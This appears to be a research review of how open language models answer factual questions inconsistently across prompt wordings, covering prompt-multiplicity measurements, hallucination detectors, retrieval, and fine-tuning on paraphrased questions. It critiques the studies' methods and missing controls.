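In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompts and counted the errors that stayed the same. They tested 16 open models, from GPT-J 6B to Llama 3 8B, on eight benchmarks: TruthfulQA, Med-HALT (medical questions), Wiki-FACTOR (choosing the true continuation of a Wikipedia text), CommonsenseQA, FEVER, TrueFalse, HotpotQA and an English multiple-choice version of TriviaQA. Each benchmark had 10 to 50 versions of the prompt.

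The researchers use "prompt multiplicity" for cases in which prompts give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They measure it in two ways:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two prompts lead to different answers.
- *Self-consistency* is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer to a given question.

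If a model gives one answer under 18 of 20 prompts and another under the other two, its self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A split of 17 to 3 gives about 0.75. Ganesh and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8, so a question counts as stable if it gets the same answer under at least roughly nine prompts in ten. A question counts as ambiguous if even one prompt produces a different answer.

The threshold classifies each question as consistently correct, consistently wrong or random. A question below the threshold counts as random even if the model answers it correctly under the benchmark's standard prompt.

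A Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease shows why it matters whether a model's errors are consistent. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed, which a cautious user could notice by asking again. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy, so asking again would only make the wrong answer look more reliable.

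### Stable averages and unstable answers

On Med-HALT, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was below 0.5 percentage points for seven of the 16 models, but four of those seven changed their answers to more than half the questions. Ambiguity was above 50% for ten of the 16 and ranged from 31% for Llama 3 8B Instruct to 70% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

Accuracy on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT was typically 25% to 30%, but Ganesh and colleagues put the share of consistently correct answers at only 15% to 20%. The rest were consistently wrong or random. Accuracy and ambiguity set limits on both classes:

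- Random questions can't outnumber ambiguous ones.
- Questions that aren't ambiguous get the same answer under every prompt. The share of them that is always right can't exceed the average accuracy, so the share that is always wrong must be at least 100% − ambiguity − accuracy.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Random, at most | Always the same wrong answer, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
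| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0 ± 1.0% | 21.8% | 45.2% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8 ± 0.4% | 60.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3 ± 0.8% | 17.1% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6 ± 0.2% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| OPT-30B | TruthfulQA | 22.6 ± 0.9% | 23.4% | 54.1% |
| OPT-30B | Med-HALT | 28.3 ± 0.4% | 50.0% | 21.7% |

Llama 2 13B Chat has nearly the same accuracy on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT. At least two thirds of its errors on TruthfulQA are the same wrong answer every time, while most of its errors on Med-HALT could be random. Ganesh and colleagues find the same contrast across models, with Wiki-FACTOR in between.

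They attribute it to the questions, since a model may have learned TruthfulQA's misconceptions from the web. When asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks instead of Claudette Colvin, who had refused nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, its unstable answers were often numbers, such as the number of hours without progress that counts as arrested labour.

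But Ganesh and colleagues also varied the prompts differently for the two benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, they shuffled the six solved examples that came before every question. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options. A model that always picks the first option would change its answer with almost every shuffle, even if it had no doubt about the medical question. Some of the difference between the results on the two benchmarks may therefore come from sensitivity to option order.

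Other benchmarks show that stability can be a poor guide to accuracy when a model is guessing. On FEVER, where a model judges whether a claim is true, Bloom 7.1B had an accuracy of 50.0% and an ambiguity of 0.6%, so it must have given nearly every claim the same verdict. On the similar TrueFalse benchmark, its accuracy was again about 50%, but its ambiguity was 100%.

### Whether detectors find errors or inconsistency

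Ganesh and colleagues also tested four simple detection scores. Two used the probabilities of the answer options, a third compared the model's internal representations of the question and answer, and the fourth was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. For each model, they averaged each score separately over correct and incorrect answers, then used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the two averages differed reliably across the 16 models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers.

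Testing four scores on three benchmarks gave 12 tests for consistency and 12 for correctness. At the 5% level, 11 of the consistency tests were significant, but only six of the correctness tests were. On TruthfulQA, all four scores separated consistent from inconsistent answers, but none separated correct from incorrect ones.

The researchers conclude that detectors find inconsistency rather than errors. This is convincing for TruthfulQA, where many errors are stable, but too strong as a general rule, because half the tests for correctness also succeeded. A p-value also shows only whether an average difference is reliable, not how well a score classifies individual answers.

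None of the four scores compared answers to different wordings of the same question. A detector that compares them measures consistency, so the answer "Rosa Parks" would pass it easily.

### What retrieval changes

Correcting a misconception that stays the same across wordings requires outside information, such as a document retrieved from Wikipedia. Ganesh and colleagues tested retrieval on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, using ten paraphrases of each prompt and a search program that matches words. With retrieval, more answers became consistently correct, but many consistent errors became random.

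Rewording a question could change which documents the search retrieved. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, this happened for 27% of the consistently correct questions, 45% of the consistently wrong ones and 73% of the random ones. On FEVER, the figures were 88%, 90% and 93%, so changes in the documents explain much less there.

In one case, the model without retrieval consistently gave 1992 as the year a bar owner retired. With retrieval, it gave the correct year, 1989, but only when a paraphrase retrieved the right document, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. Ganesh and colleagues count this as added instability, but it is also an improvement, because the model was now sometimes right and comparing its answers across paraphrases could have flagged the errors.

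### How far the results reach

These are old models with at most 30 billion parameters, and none reasons before answering. Multiple-choice options also limit which errors a model can make. GPT-4.1 gave mixed results on about a quarter of SimpleQA questions in free-form tests with ordinary paraphrases. That result is a better guide to how stronger models behave.

Most importantly, few of the prompt changes were rewordings. In the main experiments, Ganesh and colleagues paraphrased only Wiki-FACTOR, where ambiguity ranged from 37% to 48%. A small model wrote those paraphrases, and nobody checked whether they preserved the original meaning.

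### Never right, or always wrong in the same way

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of detectors. It covers 14 methods for detecting or correcting false answers, but only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers reworded questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if any of these changes produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for an error that changes arbitrarily, so "recoverable" and "persistent" errors, respectively, would be clearer names.

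With ten paraphrases, 62% of wrong answers were recoverable, 36% were persistent and 2% involved an admission of uncertainty. But the median share of correct answers on recoverable questions was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so a majority vote across wordings would usually still be wrong, and some of the recoveries may be lucky guesses.

Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed 34% of persistent errors and 36% of recoverable ones. These similar rates need not contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that consistent errors are much harder to detect, because a persistent error need not be consistent. A model that answers "Edison", "Tesla", "Gray", "Marconi" and "Meucci" is wrong every time, but all five answers differ. A detector that looks for disagreement would miss the error only if the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

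When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of the total, and admissions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The detectors missed 50% of the remaining persistent errors, although results varied widely between detectors. The fall in persistent errors overstates the improvement, because one admission of uncertainty under any tested condition was enough to reclassify a question, even if the model still gave a confident false answer to the original wording.

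## Training models on paraphrased questions

Training offers another way to find out why models fail on reworded questions. Researchers can train a model on many wordings of questions about some facts, then test it on other facts. If the model had already learned those other facts but could recall them only under certain phrasings, its answers should become more consistent across wordings, but the training can't supply facts it never learned.

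### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Physics of Language Models*, controlling all the training text about each fact. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and used templates to generate six-sentence biographies. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone (pretraining), then on questions and answers about half of the people (fine-tuning). They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the pretraining data.

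These are the results for a model with 124 million parameters:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
| --- | --- |
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

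The model in the first row could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered few questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name in the text. A larger model, more passes over the biographies and different fine-tuning settings barely improved accuracy.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on a single fixed biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences rather than from the person's name, and a question contains only the name. When the model had been trained on five wordings with the sentences shuffled, a probe could identify nearly every attribute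 as soon as the name appeared.

Shuffling the sentences without rewording them helped more than rewording them without shuffling, so varying the text before a fact mattered more than varying how the fact was worded.

This is a clear case of a model that has encoded a fact but can't recall it, even after later practice with questions. A failure to improve with training therefore doesn't prove that a fact is missing. The result is less relevant to famous facts, since a model trained on the web has read about Bell and the telephone in many contexts. Even rare facts may be easier to recall than those in this experiment, because giving some of the invented people several biographies also improved answers about people who had only one.

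### Later tests of varied wording

The 2023 models were tiny, so the percentages don't apply to current systems. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Lee, Huang and colleagues tested varied wording on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They continued the models' pretraining on 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. Some models trained on each original document repeatedly, while others cycled through the original and nine paraphrases.

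Paraphrases helped the larger models, but only with small batches. A batch is the set of texts a model processes before each update to its parameters. With small batches, repeating the original text eventually made the model worse, and paraphrasing delayed this decline. Large batches seem to delay it too, because they contain more unrelated text. With batches of 1,024, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on multiple-choice factual questions rose from 34.3% to 37.2% after repetition and 37.5% after paraphrasing. Training on textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages about the same material raised it to 42.3%.

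Lee and colleagues suggest that batch size explains why Allen-Zhu and Li found a benefit in 2023 using batches of 96, while a 2024 study using batches of 2,048 did not. However, Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the central comparison of the 2023 experiment, because they didn't fine-tune their models on questions about some documents and test them on questions about others.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen 3 4B twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. They trained on one example at a time, the setting in which variety should matter most. They trained one version of the model on a repeated statement of each fact in two fixed formats, and another on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the first version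 correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, and the second 46%.

How well the model retained the original fact depended on how it learned the later ones. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, accuracy on the original fact was 44% to 48% when the model learned the later ones with varied examples and 8% to 9% when it learned them as repeated statements, regardless of how it had learned the original. Even when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. The training used by O'Neill and colleagues had therefore made facts hard to use without fully erasing them.

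### Fine-tuning on RoParQ

These experiments varied how models learned new facts. Choi instead tried to make models more consistent on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Choi used 70% of the RoParQ dataset for training and held back 15% for testing. During training, Choi prompted the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still correct. The training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

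| Model | Subject | Accuracy | XParaCon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen 3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

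Consistency improved in five of the six comparisons. The largest gain was Llama's on general knowledge, where the average standard deviation between wordings fell from 22 points to 16. The exception was Mistral in mathematics, which became less consistent although its accuracy improved. Llama became more consistent in mathematics but less accurate.

Llama's gains are also the hardest to trust. Choi selected the questions because they had drawn inconsistent answers, and some of that inconsistency was surely due to chance. Almost any change to the model or its prompt would have changed which questions drew inconsistent answers by chance, making Llama look more consistent on the ones Choi had selected.

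Choi also used different prompts in the test, requiring only the fine-tuned models to write a paraphrase before answering. Faghih and colleagues had found that this step alone can improve accuracy, so Choi's comparison doesn't separate the effects of training and prompting. Testing the original models with the new prompt would have separated them. Choi tested the fine-tuned models only on RoParQ, so it's unknown whether the gains hold on other datasets.

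### Steadier answers from Qwen 3 8B

Yu and colleagues used free-form questions and a wider range of tests. They used their generator to produce difficult paraphrases of questions from the SimpleQuestions training set, then fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B, again with LoRA, to give the listed answer to each. They included questions whether or not the model could already answer them.

For the test, four models each wrote eight paraphrases of every question, and a judge removed those that changed the meaning. These are the results before and after fine-tuning, in percent:

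| Test questions | Writer of the paraphrases | Average | Strict | Any wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQuestions | Yu and colleagues' generator | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| SimpleQuestions | Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.2 → 26.7 | 6.3 → 18.7 | 41.2 → 35.9 |
| SimpleQuestions | Qwen 3 8B | 24.5 → 27.4 | 10.8 → 19.1 | 40.8 → 35.9 |
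| PopQA | Yu and colleagues' generator | 14.3 → 17.0 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 → 17.9 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |
| PopQA | Qwen 2.5 32B | 16.7 → 18.1 | 7.9 → 11.1 | 26.2 → 24.1 |
| PopQA | Qwen 3 8B | 17.1 → 18.7 | 9.2 → 12.9 | 24.5 → 23.0 |

In the first row, the share of questions the model answered correctly in some wordings but not all (any-wording minus strict accuracy) fell from 32% to 19%. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one wording, it answered 16% correctly in every wording before training and 48% after.

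Any-wording accuracy fell in all eight rows while strict accuracy rose. If training had mainly added facts, the model should have answered more questions correctly in at least one wording. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model became better at giving answers it already had, and the pattern fits that explanation well. The gains also extend to paraphrases by other models, so Qwen didn't just adapt to the quirks of one generator. The gains are smaller on PopQA, a different set of questions.

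### Other ways to get the same pattern

A model can also give more consistent answers by varying its guesses less. As on multiple-choice questions, guessing afresh for each wording raises any-wording accuracy and lowers strict accuracy, while repeating one guess brings the two together. If training taught Qwen to stick to one guess, its strict accuracy would rise and its any-wording accuracy would fall, even though it could recall no more facts than before.

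Average accuracy would stay the same in that case, whereas Qwen's rose by 1 to 5 points. But training on listed answers can also teach a model which answers are common, and always guessing the most common nationality, for example, is right more often than guessing at random.

Learning the answer format could also help. A model may learn from the training answers whether the dataset expects a city or a country, or a full name or a short one. It may also stop replying "unknown", which is never a useful answer in this test. The prompt already required a bare answer, so there is less to learn about format. Format learning alone can't explain the whole pattern, because it should also raise any-wording accuracy, but combined with less varied guessing it could produce all three changes.

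The totals don't show which questions improved, either. Qwen could have learned some new facts and lost access to others. Comparing each question's results before and after training would settle this. If training improved Qwen's access to facts it already knew, most of the questions it now answers correctly in every wording should be ones it previously answered correctly in several wordings.

### The missing controls

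Two control models would make the case for better access much stronger, but neither Choi nor Yu and colleagues report them. Both would train on as many questions as the paraphrase-trained model, but without paraphrases. The fairest control would repeat each original question as often as the paraphrase-trained model sees its paraphrases, so that both models get the same facts and the same amount of training. The second could use that many different questions in their original wording, to check whether varying the facts works as well as varying the wording.

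In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on PopQA questions without paraphrasing them. Accuracy on other PopQA questions rose by 4.7 to 6.0 points. That is at least as large as most of the gains in average accuracy above, so paraphrases may not be necessary for those gains. They tested each question in only one wording, so their results don't show whether training without paraphrases also raises strict accuracy.

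The other addition is a check that the training and test questions concern different facts, because training on paraphrases can teach a model new facts. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on paraphrased questions, with the correct answers, about 100 facts it had got wrong. Its accuracy on those facts rose from 4.8% to 92.4%. The new knowledge was fragile, and accuracy was only 30.9% when the prompt contained misleading material, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer.

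Yang and colleagues did remove test questions that shared a fact with the training questions, so their main experiment is better evidence about access to stored facts. Instead of fine-tuning models on listed answers, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers given without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. When they sampled up to 256 answers per question, the original models gave at least one correct answer to nearly as many questions as the trained models did, which suggests that training mostly made existing answers more likely. With that many attempts, some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. But taking the most common of 32 answers from an original model raised accuracy only slightly, so training did more than make the models repeat the answers they already gave most often.

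*Beyond Reasoning* does not use paraphrases. Its method did not clearly help on SimpleQA, where the models answered correctly so rarely that there was little to reward. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar transfer with reasoning turned on. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA improved results on several other closed-book tests, although the reasoning did not look any better to a human reader.

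Training can also make a model's errors more stable. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The reasoning before a correct answer often contained false statements, and the reward reinforced those too. In multiple-choice tests, the models became 4.8 points more likely to choose such a statement, compared with 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The increase was about as large for statements the model had retracted while reasoning.

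Strict accuracy counts only consistent correct answers, so it can't show this kind of change. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, the share of SimpleQuestions items it got wrong in every wording rose from 61.7% to 64.6% with their own paraphrases. They don't report how often Qwen gave the same wrong answer each time. If it did so more often after fine-tuning, comparing its answers across wordings would catch fewer of its errors.
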